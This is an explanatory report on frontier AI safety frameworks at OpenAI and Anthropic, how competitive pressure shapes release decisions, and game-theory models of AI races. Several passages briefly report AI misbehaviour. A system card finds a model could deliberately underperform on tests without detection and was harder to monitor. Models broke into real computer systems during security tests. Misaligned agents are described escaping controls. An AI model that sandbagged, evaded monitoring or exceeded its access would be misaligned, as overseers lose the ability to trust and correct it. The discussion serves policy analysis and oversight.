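# Competitive pressure and the release of dangerous AI models under safety frameworks

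## What a safety framework promises and who decides on a release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The leading companies that build such models have published safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policies differ a good deal but have parts in common. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The common parts it lists include timetables for testing and plans to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the protections are ready.

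The value of these policies depends on cases where following them puts a company at a disadvantage. Suppose a company has finished training a model, and a rival will launch a competing one next week. The model's results on automated tests are slightly below the level that would signal danger. Biologists need another two weeks to finish studying how much the model helps with real laboratory work. Does the company's policy require it to delay the release until that study is done?

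Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, it does not have to. The explanation follows a model from training to launch, starting with what OpenAI counts as dangerous.

### What counts as dangerous

OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", which leaves out most of the harm that AI can do. Severe harm is defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what the tools of about 2021 allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three kinds of ability met those criteria in 2025: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of abilities that it studies without setting thresholds, and it removed persuasion from the framework.

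OpenAI set two capability thresholds for each of the three areas, which are levels of ability that trigger extra requirements. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from existing ways to cause severe harm, while a model at the Critical threshold creates a new way to cause severe harm that has no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment, makes a biological threat from start to finish without a person |
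| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without a person, or carries out new attack strategies given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for months on end |

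At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model and must protect the model against theft while building it. For self-improvement, protection against theft is the only specific requirement at this level. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In April 2025 it had not worked out what those safeguards would be, so its rule was to halt further development until it had. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating in September 2026, to GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity.

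OpenAI's documents treat loss of control less consistently. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, defines it as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That document also sets a far lower bar for severity, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. In the Preparedness Framework, loss of control has no threshold of its own. OpenAI instead treats a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a second way the other harms could happen. Such a model might carry out a cyberattack itself, for example, instead of helping a criminal do it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this much better than the single sentence on the subject in the first version, from 2023, but points out that only a High rating in cybersecurity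 clearly triggers protections against it.

### From training to launch

If OpenAI forecasts that a model still in development might pose a severe risk, it picks an intermediate version to examine before training ends. The framework also applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. This includes every frontier model meant for outside customers and some internal deployments, where the company itself uses an agent that substantially advances the state of the art. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, decides whether the framework applies.

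The next step is capability testing, in which testers try to draw out the most that the model can do, using its strongest settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses. The questions on biological weapons cover five stages, from the idea to the release of an agent, and include how to fix problems in laboratory work. OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold. It also runs "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and assessments by outside testers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company now improved models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up.

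Only the automated tests are compulsory for every model the framework covers. A deep dive happens if the advisory group asks for one, and OpenAI promises outside testing only when it thinks a deployment warrants it and a suitable tester is available. This is why the company in the example does not have to wait for its biologists. The 2023 version made a firmer promise that qualified independent parties would audit the results. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI ignored that promise, which makes the newer wording weaker but more honest. There is also some doubt about who does this work at OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

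Staff then compile the scores into a Capabilities Report, and the advisory group compares them with the thresholds. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. The scores alone don't settle the finding, because the group is also supposed to use "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. If the scores are below the line, as in the example, the group may conclude that the model is not at High and recommend nothing further, or it may ask for the biologists' results.

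The wording of the thresholds also leaves room for interpretation. The same critic observed that a reader cannot tell whether the High threshold for biology means that a model would enable one novice in ten thousand to make a weapon, or all of them. A low test score is also weak evidence of safety. OpenAI itself regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. The critic replied that the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound. Testers can get one by adding a margin for what better testing would have revealed, but the 2025 text mentions no such margin.

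OpenAI has since moved some way towards this. In its governance framework, it commits to allowing for safety margins and reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. It did so in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. This is a more cautious way to read an unclear result, but OpenAI reports it as past practice without committing to it. Anthropic has met the same difficulty. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research had come to require judgments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk so that it would not rely on those judgments alone.

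If a model does reach High, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could happen, the measures against each, the evidence that those measures work, and the remaining risk. OpenAI might guard against malicious users by watching for misuse and banning offenders, restricting access to customers it trusts, or training the model to refuse dangerous requests. It might guard against a misaligned model by having another AI system monitor the model's actions, or by cutting off the model's internet access. These are examples, and the company may choose other measures.

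The advisory group has to decide whether the chosen measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and I think this is the widest gap in the procedure.

The critic objected that the phrase is true of any safe release at any level of danger, so staff cannot tell from it how sure they must be. OpenAI sets a pass mark for each safeguard, but the framework does not include the figures. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged the model's safeguards sufficient and reported that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor. It did not state what score would have been too low. Other industries handle this with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star", with a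 framework to codify the practice still in preparation.

After reading both reports, the advisory group recommends deployment, more testing of the safeguards, or stronger measures. The group is supposed to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Its recommendation then goes to OpenAI's leadership. If leadership approves, the company launches the model and publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

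System cards can be frank. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and that, when testers pushed it to, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. But OpenAI published the card on the day of the launch and corrected some of its figures nearly three weeks later. When a card comes out at launch, outsiders can point out its faults only after the model is already on sale.

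Testing before launch also misses some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use by the company's own staff exposed failures that existing tests had not caught, after which the company paused access and built new tests. Partly for such reasons, OpenAI now puts more weight on the stages before launch, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers research, internal deployment and external deployment separately.

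### Who may overrule whom

OpenAI's leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains, and can decide without the advisory group taking part. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. In the example, the group could ask for the biologists' two weeks and the chief executive could refuse.

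The board can reverse leadership's decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee gained a stronger position in October 2025, when OpenAI completed its restructuring into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, overseen by a nonprofit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, lists the conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained. On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, and the committee, now part of the nonprofit's board, can halt a release.

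Whether it would is disputed. The 2025 critique predicted that OpenAI would do whatever its leadership wanted, and doubted that the advisory group, the committee or the board would successfully object. There is now some evidence against that. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had twice formally requested a delay, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays, so it is unclear whether a rival was close either time. Not For Private Gain also says that the committee is made up of part-time board members with no known staff of their own for this work, and that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sits on the company's board.

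Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the company's management, has been able to request external review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. These powers do not include a veto over a model's release.

All these arrangements began as voluntary promises. OpenAI (2025) presented its framework to the Paris AI summit as part of its progress on "voluntary commitments" made at earlier summits in Britain and South Korea. Companies can also change the frameworks they write. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI began another rewrite in August 2026. Some state laws now attach penalties to some of these promises, but the company that profits from a release still mostly chooses the tests, reads the results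 and decides whether to go ahead.

People disagree about how a company will use that freedom when a rival is close. Some think competition outweighs the framework, and that a company will interpret its own rules loosely enough to launch on time. Others defend lowering safeguards when a less careful rival has already released something as dangerous, because holding out alone would then do little to reduce the risk. More hopeful observers think a company can compete and still release safely if it prepares its tests and safeguards early enough. Others think the decision depends less on any danger to the public than on whether the company wants to keep a powerful model from rivals, who could train their own models on its outputs. Some conclude that only law, or an agreement among the companies, can change the incentive, since a firm that waits alone bears the whole disadvantage of waiting.

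## The view that competition outweighs the framework

Some people expect a company to follow its safety framework while it has little to lose by doing so, and to reinterpret or rewrite the framework once a rival is close. They can expect this without thinking anyone at the company is dishonest, because a company that would gain billions by being first has a reason to decide every unclear case under its framework in favour of release.

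### What staff and critics say in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" on the theory that no rival would be as careful. He also believed that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*).

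Two senior people who still worked at Anthropic backed parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking only for himself, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had by then signed a petition that makes a similar point. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories accept that no company can risk slowing down alone.

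A paper from outside the companies, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), argues that trying to be the first to reach human-level general AI risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and the rules that govern them. The argument mainly concerns the United States and China.

Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 on which more senior people had said much the same as Coxon. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) cites the safety researchers who left OpenAI and other companies in 2024, complaining that launch dates were taking precedence over safety. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that more safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026.

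Coxon had no obvious financial motive for what he said. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested. But four months is a short time to judge a company, and he worked on training models, not on deciding when to release them. The statements from Coxon, Marks and the petitioners are also mostly about the decision to keep building more powerful models. None describes a particular launch at which managers set the framework aside.

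Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (quoted in Huamani, 2026). It has to keep that promise even though the balance of benefits and harms from a release can look very different to a company than to everyone else.

### Harm that the company does not pay for

In an example with invented figures, releasing a model a month early would earn a company $2 billion, but skipping that month of testing would add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost society $1 trillion. Society's expected loss from the early release is 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion, so society would do better to wait.

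The company cannot lose more than it has. If the most it can lose is $100 billion, its own expected loss is 0.5% of that, or $0.5 billion, so it gains an expected $1.5 billion by releasing early.

On these figures, the company has a reason to skip any test that would remove less than 2 percentage points of risk, while society would want every test that removes more than 0.2 points. A manager could apply OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" in good faith at either level, so an incentive can defeat a written policy without anyone breaking it.

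The $100 billion cap now looks too low. Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to list at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion. Anthropic has since listed, and the Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. If a company stood to lose $1 trillion in the accident, its expected loss would be $5 billion, the same as society's, so it would wait.

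Rising valuations may not reliably make companies more careful, even though a more valuable company has more to lose. An accident might not wipe out a company's whole market value, because investors would mark the shares down only by what they expected the company to pay in damages and lose in business. That could be far less than the harm. A high valuation also makes speed worth more. If being a month early adds just 1% to the value of a $1 trillion company, the gain is $10 billion, compared with $2 billion for a $200 billion company, and the larger company releases early even if it would lose everything in an accident. The accident that Hubinger fears would also cost far more than any company is worth.

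### A race in which the racers share the disaster

The example counts only the financial loss an accident would cause owners and staff, but the accident could also kill them, along with everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which teams cut back on safety even though a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for its rivals.

In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster.

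A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's strength. The leader is ahead by d in capability and has chosen safety s. The follower can stay behind, in which case the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower expects (1 − e) × s. Or it can undercut the leader by dropping its own safety to just below s − d, which is enough to win, and expect about s − d. Undercutting pays when

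s − d > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

By Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a leader that wants to stay ahead can therefore be no safer than d/e, its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With enmity of 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With enmity of 0.2 or less, the same lead would allow complete safety.

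The leader cuts its own safety because the follower could undercut it, even if the follower never does anything reckless. A company that feels this pressure might therefore point to a rival that has so far behaved well.

The paper also varies the number of teams and the amount of information. It draws each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, which measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas at μ = 1, where the largest possible gap in capability counts for as much as dropping every precaution.

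| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams mean more danger in all of these cases, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are many teams.

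Information makes things worse because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. AI companies give their rivals much of this information by publishing test scores at each launch, and they sometimes reveal more. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters in September 2026 that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best released model. By this reasoning, such an announcement gives rivals a reason to hurry.

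The direction of the effects might carry over to real companies, but the percentages are not forecasts. They follow from the assumption that each added unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit, a tradeoff nobody has measured for AI.

### When speed pays despite the risk of being caught

Armstrong and colleagues model a race that happens only once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) makes the race more realistic by letting companies sell products during it and by including the chance that a careless one is found out and loses business.

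The modelled race lasts many rounds, and in each round a firm develops its AI safely or unsafely. Safe development costs more and takes longer. An unsafe firm moves, for example, 1.5 times as fast. Firms earn some income every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. In any round, an unsafe firm may be found out and lose that round's income. It may also suffer a disaster and lose everything it has won.

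In the model, some firms always act safely, some always act unsafely, and others start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Firms tend to adopt the strategies of firms that earn more, and Han and colleagues calculate which strategies spread.

Whether two firms do better by both being safe depends on how long the race is. In a short race, the final prize is much larger than the income from each round. Two safe firms can expect half the prize each. Two unsafe firms finish 1.5 times as fast, but each keeps its winnings only if it avoids disaster. If p is the chance of disaster, the firms do better by both being safe when 1.5 × (1 − p) is less than 1, which means when p is above 33%.

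But an unsafe firm that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour spreads whenever p is below 78%. When p is between 33% and 78%, this leaves all the firms worse off than if they had all behaved safely. With five firms in the race, the upper limit rises to 94%.

The risk of being caught does not change these limits, because an unsafe firm that is caught loses some income, which matters little compared with the prize. Han and colleagues also modeled a firm that keeps losing income in later rounds after it is caught, and the result for the short race was the same.

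In a long race, regular income matters most, and the chance of being caught has a large effect. With the figures in the paper's main example, a 50% chance of being caught in each round is enough to favour safe firms over unsafe ones, even with no risk of disaster. The paper finds that firms in a long race can even be too cautious, in which case less monitoring would leave them better off.

The 33% threshold does not excuse AI companies for cutting corners, even though few people would put the added risk from one early release anywhere near a third. Below that threshold, all the firms in the model cut corners, and this is the best outcome by the model's measure of welfare, which is the firms' average payoff. One version includes a disaster's harm to the other racers, but no version includes harm to the public. If the accident costs outsiders $1 trillion, as in the invented example, low-risk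 corner-cutting can be profitable for every firm in the race and still be bad for society.

### Why a bigger catastrophe may not deter anyone

It is natural to hope that a large enough danger would frighten every company into waiting. Tan's model, from December 2025, challenges that hope.

Two players are each able to deploy a powerful AI, and the first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and creates a market worth V. The follower gets a share S of the market and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

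Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The catastrophe term, D, appears in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels when a player compares the two. The difference is (1 − 2S) × π × V − I, which depends only on the market and the cost of deploying.

In an invented example, deployment costs $10 billion, the market is worth $100 billion, the follower gets no share of it, the chance of safety is 90%, and a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion. The leader expects to lose $20 billion, because $90 billion of expected income does not cover $100 billion of expected catastrophe and the $10 billion deployment cost. The follower expects to lose $100 billion. Each player would therefore rather deploy first, even though it expects to lose money by doing so. If the catastrophe were twice as costly, the expected losses would be $120 billion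 and $200 billion, and the leader would still be $80 billion better off than the follower.

Tan calls the range in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it covers markets worth between about $11 billion and $122 billion. A worse catastrophe raises only the upper limit, so the region grows.

The incentive to go first grows if a company believes it is safer than its rival. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 90% and the rival's at 85%. Following then means an expected loss of $150 billion, and the advantage of going first rises from $80 billion to $130 billion. Tan calls the extra $50 billion a "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference in safety, so the companies that fear a catastrophe most have the most reason to release first.

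Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until summer 2026, describes something close to this view in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). He does not doubt that the company's founders were sincere or that its staff are altruistic, and he thinks this is part of the difficulty. People who believe Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He was disturbed by how much it took for the company to make any decision that risked falling behind. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing ahead as desirable.

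Zarkesh had been at Anthropic for nearly two years, which makes him a better-placed witness than Coxon. *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of his letter, gives two of his examples. Anthropic changed its pledge to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, and it reversed a decision to end "zero data retention", under which it does not keep customers' data. Zarkesh attributes both changes to competition, but a company can have several reasons for changing a policy, and his letter is one person's reading of them. He also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, such as delaying the first stage of training for its next model, which a company that cared only about its lead would not have done.

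The weak point in Tan's argument is the assumption that waiting achieves nothing because the other player will deploy at the same moment, with the same chance of catastrophe. Suppose instead that if one player waits, there is some chance the other waits too, and that neither gains or loses anything if both wait. A bigger catastrophe then does deter deployment, because it lowers the chance needed to justify waiting. In the example with a $1 trillion catastrophe, a player should wait only if that chance is above 80%. The threshold falls to 40% for a $2 trillion catastrophe and 8% for a $10 trillion one.

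Tan acknowledges that a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reached a more hopeful result. In their model, mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their players are deciding whether to start a race, whereas his are already in one and assume the other side is accelerating. So the disagreement is largely about whether a company can still influence what its rivals do.

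Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it changed what the competitors stood to gain or lose. This prediction was partly tested in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems during security tests. Nolan reports that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated, which counts against a strict version of the prediction. But both were reportedly working on more powerful models, and OpenAI started training its next one on August 28, about five weeks after it disclosed its incident.

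### Which assumptions hold for AI companies

The models assume calculating players in simple races, and these assumptions may not fit the companies well. Experiments with real people in such games are a separate kind of evidence.

The assumption of a single prize does not fit ordinary releases well, because several companies sell similar models at the same time. If investors expected one of them to take the whole market, it would be hard to explain why both OpenAI and Anthropic could hope to be worth more than $1 trillion. Rendall and colleagues also note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

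Much of the pressure remains, however, even when the follower gets a share of the market. If the follower in the Tan example received 30%, going first would still beat following in any market worth more than $28 billion, although deployment would carry an expected loss until the market was worth about $175 billion. The suicide region disappears only when the follower gets about 48%.

Whether a company follows its framework therefore depends on how much of the market it would lose by coming second with a particular model. If the company is going to replace that model within months anyway, it might lose very little by delaying a few weeks, and there is a good chance it will follow the framework. Frameworks matter most for models that could greatly speed up AI research, but a company is less likely to follow its framework for these models because it may expect a rival who gets there first to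 stay ahead for good.

A fixed trade-off between speed and safety is only partly realistic. According to Nolan, executives at both companies have argued that more powerful models tend to follow users' intentions better, though they can do more harm when they don't. Where that is true, some safety work improves the product, so the company has no reason to skimp on it. Companies can also start tests earlier or run several at once. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this raises μ, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and no information about capabilities, increasing μ from 1 to 2 reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to zero.

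Some checks, such as the biologists' two-week study, still take time whatever the company does. Companies are therefore most likely to face the trade-off in the last tests before a release. Whether they have shortened those tests has to be checked against their past releases.

Armstrong and colleagues also leave out repeat customers, as does Tan, although AI companies depend on subscriptions and business contracts. In Han and colleagues' long race, income from repeat customers keeps firms acting safely. But it has this effect only if a company believes the race will be long. If its leaders expect AI far beyond human ability within a few years, winning the race will matter more to them than next year's subscriptions. Coxon's description of Anthropic fits that expectation.

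Customer pressure also works only if customers find out about a failure. They soon notice if a model deletes their files or writes bad code, and they can switch to a competitor, but they can't tell from using it whether the company skipped a laboratory study on biological weapons. Outsiders learn about such tests largely from the company's own system card. The fear of losing customers probably makes companies careful about everyday failures, but it gives them much less reason to guard against the rare and severe harms that safety frameworks cover.

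## The view that safeguards may be lowered when rivals are less careful

A company can hold back only its own models. If a less careful rival releases one that is just as dangerous, the public faces much of the danger anyway, and the company that waited has lost customers and some of its influence over what happens next. OpenAI and Anthropic both conclude that their requirements should depend partly on what rivals do, and each has put a competitor clause in its framework that describes how a rival's behaviour can change those requirements.

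Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, contains the fullest statement of the argument. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers' models. It says that if one developer paused to build protections while others carried on with weak ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

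This combines two claims: that holding back alone prevents little harm, and that it gives up influence. Either could be true without the other.

### How much harm one company can prevent

The claim about harm depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to the risk other models already pose. In a hypothetical example, a rival has released a weakly guarded model with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a second company is deciding whether to release an equally dangerous model with equally weak safeguards.

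If the two dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk rises to 19%. The second release adds 9 percentage points, compared with 10 if the rival's model did not exist. But if the same people would misuse either model, the total stays close to 10%, because those people already have what they need. If about four-fifths of the second model's danger comes from people who could have used the first, the total is about 12%.

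How much the risks from two companies' models overlap depends on the kind of danger. Someone who wants help with a known biological weapon can go to whichever model refuses least, so the overlap between two similar models is probably large. It shrinks if the second model is better at the task, or if the rival catches and bans people whom the second company would miss. The overlap is much smaller for misaligned models. If one company's agent breaks out of its controls and attacks other computers, the public is no safer from a similar failure at another company. Marginal risk is therefore a much better argument for relaxing a filter on users' questions than for relaxing the monitoring of a company's own agents.

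Whether the second company's influence justifies releasing its model also depends on how much danger the release adds. Suppose that by staying in the market, the company can reduce the danger from its rival's model from 10% to 8%, perhaps through safety research that the rival adopts. If its own release adds 1 point, the total is 9%, and releasing is better than holding back. If the dangers are independent, the total is about 17%, and releasing is much worse. Nobody has a good measure of the 2-point benefit, and a company can easily overrate its own good influence. Zarkesh made this complaint about Anthropic.

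The rival can make the same calculation. If the same people would misuse either model, each company can truthfully say that its own model adds almost no risk. Yet the 10% risk would disappear if both withheld their models. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and cites it as the reason for rewriting its policy.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025. It applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical ability in one of the three areas that OpenAI tracks, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires of itself, but only in that area, so a rival's weak safeguards on biology would not justify weaker ones on cyberattacks.

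OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so a rumour or a forecast should not be enough. The framework does not specify who must confirm it or what evidence is required. The clause also covers systems that a rival has built but not released, although OpenAI's public summary mentioned only releases. An outsider could rarely confirm much about the safeguards on an unreleased model, so the wider wording may make little difference.

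OpenAI must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This is a test of marginal risk, given that the rival has already released its model. In the invented example, a rise from 10% to 19% should fail the test, but a rise to 12% is arguable because OpenAI does not quantify "meaningfully".

Under the other two conditions, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI presents the latter condition as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. It does not specify how much more protective the safeguards must be, so a very small margin would be enough.

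These conditions are fairly demanding, but rivals' releases also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. OpenAI does not have to announce that a rival's model affected this judgment, or show that it remains more careful than the rival. The framework does not indicate how much weight the baseline should carry.

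A rival's release can affect the safeguards OpenAI applies to its model, but not whether the model counts as dangerous. OpenAI compares a model's abilities in biology with the tools of 2021, so a model that gives novices real help in making a weapon is at the High threshold even if three competitors offer the same help.

The clause covers the Critical threshold as well as High, so on its face it could weaken OpenAI's strictest rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) instead describes stricter isolation and monitoring for Astra, the company's first model at the Critical level. It also announces that OpenAI will extend the framework to bring together safeguards in training and deployment. It does not mention the competitor clause.

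OpenAI then rated Astra under the existing framework, and it appears not to have replaced the April 2025 text since, so the clause is probably still in effect. It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the clause in the rewrite.

### What Anthropic dropped in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy in much firmer terms. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's protections kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its protections were not ready.

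Anthropic's policy had always included an exception, however, as Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised that it would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Both exceptions were easy to miss, and Williams and Freund describe the second as an escape clause in a footnote.

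Version 3.0 divides the old commitments into two groups. Anthropic promises some protections whatever its rivals do, including its existing filters, access controls and security measures against chemical and biological misuse, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will promote but "cannot commit to following" alone.

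In its announcement, Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the protections that the old policy called for at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. The RAND Corporation had judged the highest of RAND's own security levels, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, to be "currently not possible".

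Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly measures or a pause.

They also point out that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could lower them if rivals did not match them, whereas it now begins with weaker requirements and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. This makes a large difference when nobody knows how careful the rivals are, because the weaker requirements now stay in place where the strict ones would have before. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

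### The promises that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the new policy contains Anthropic's competitor clause. It sets out three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
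| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that its risks are contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can | A single careless competitor is enough to remove the promise |
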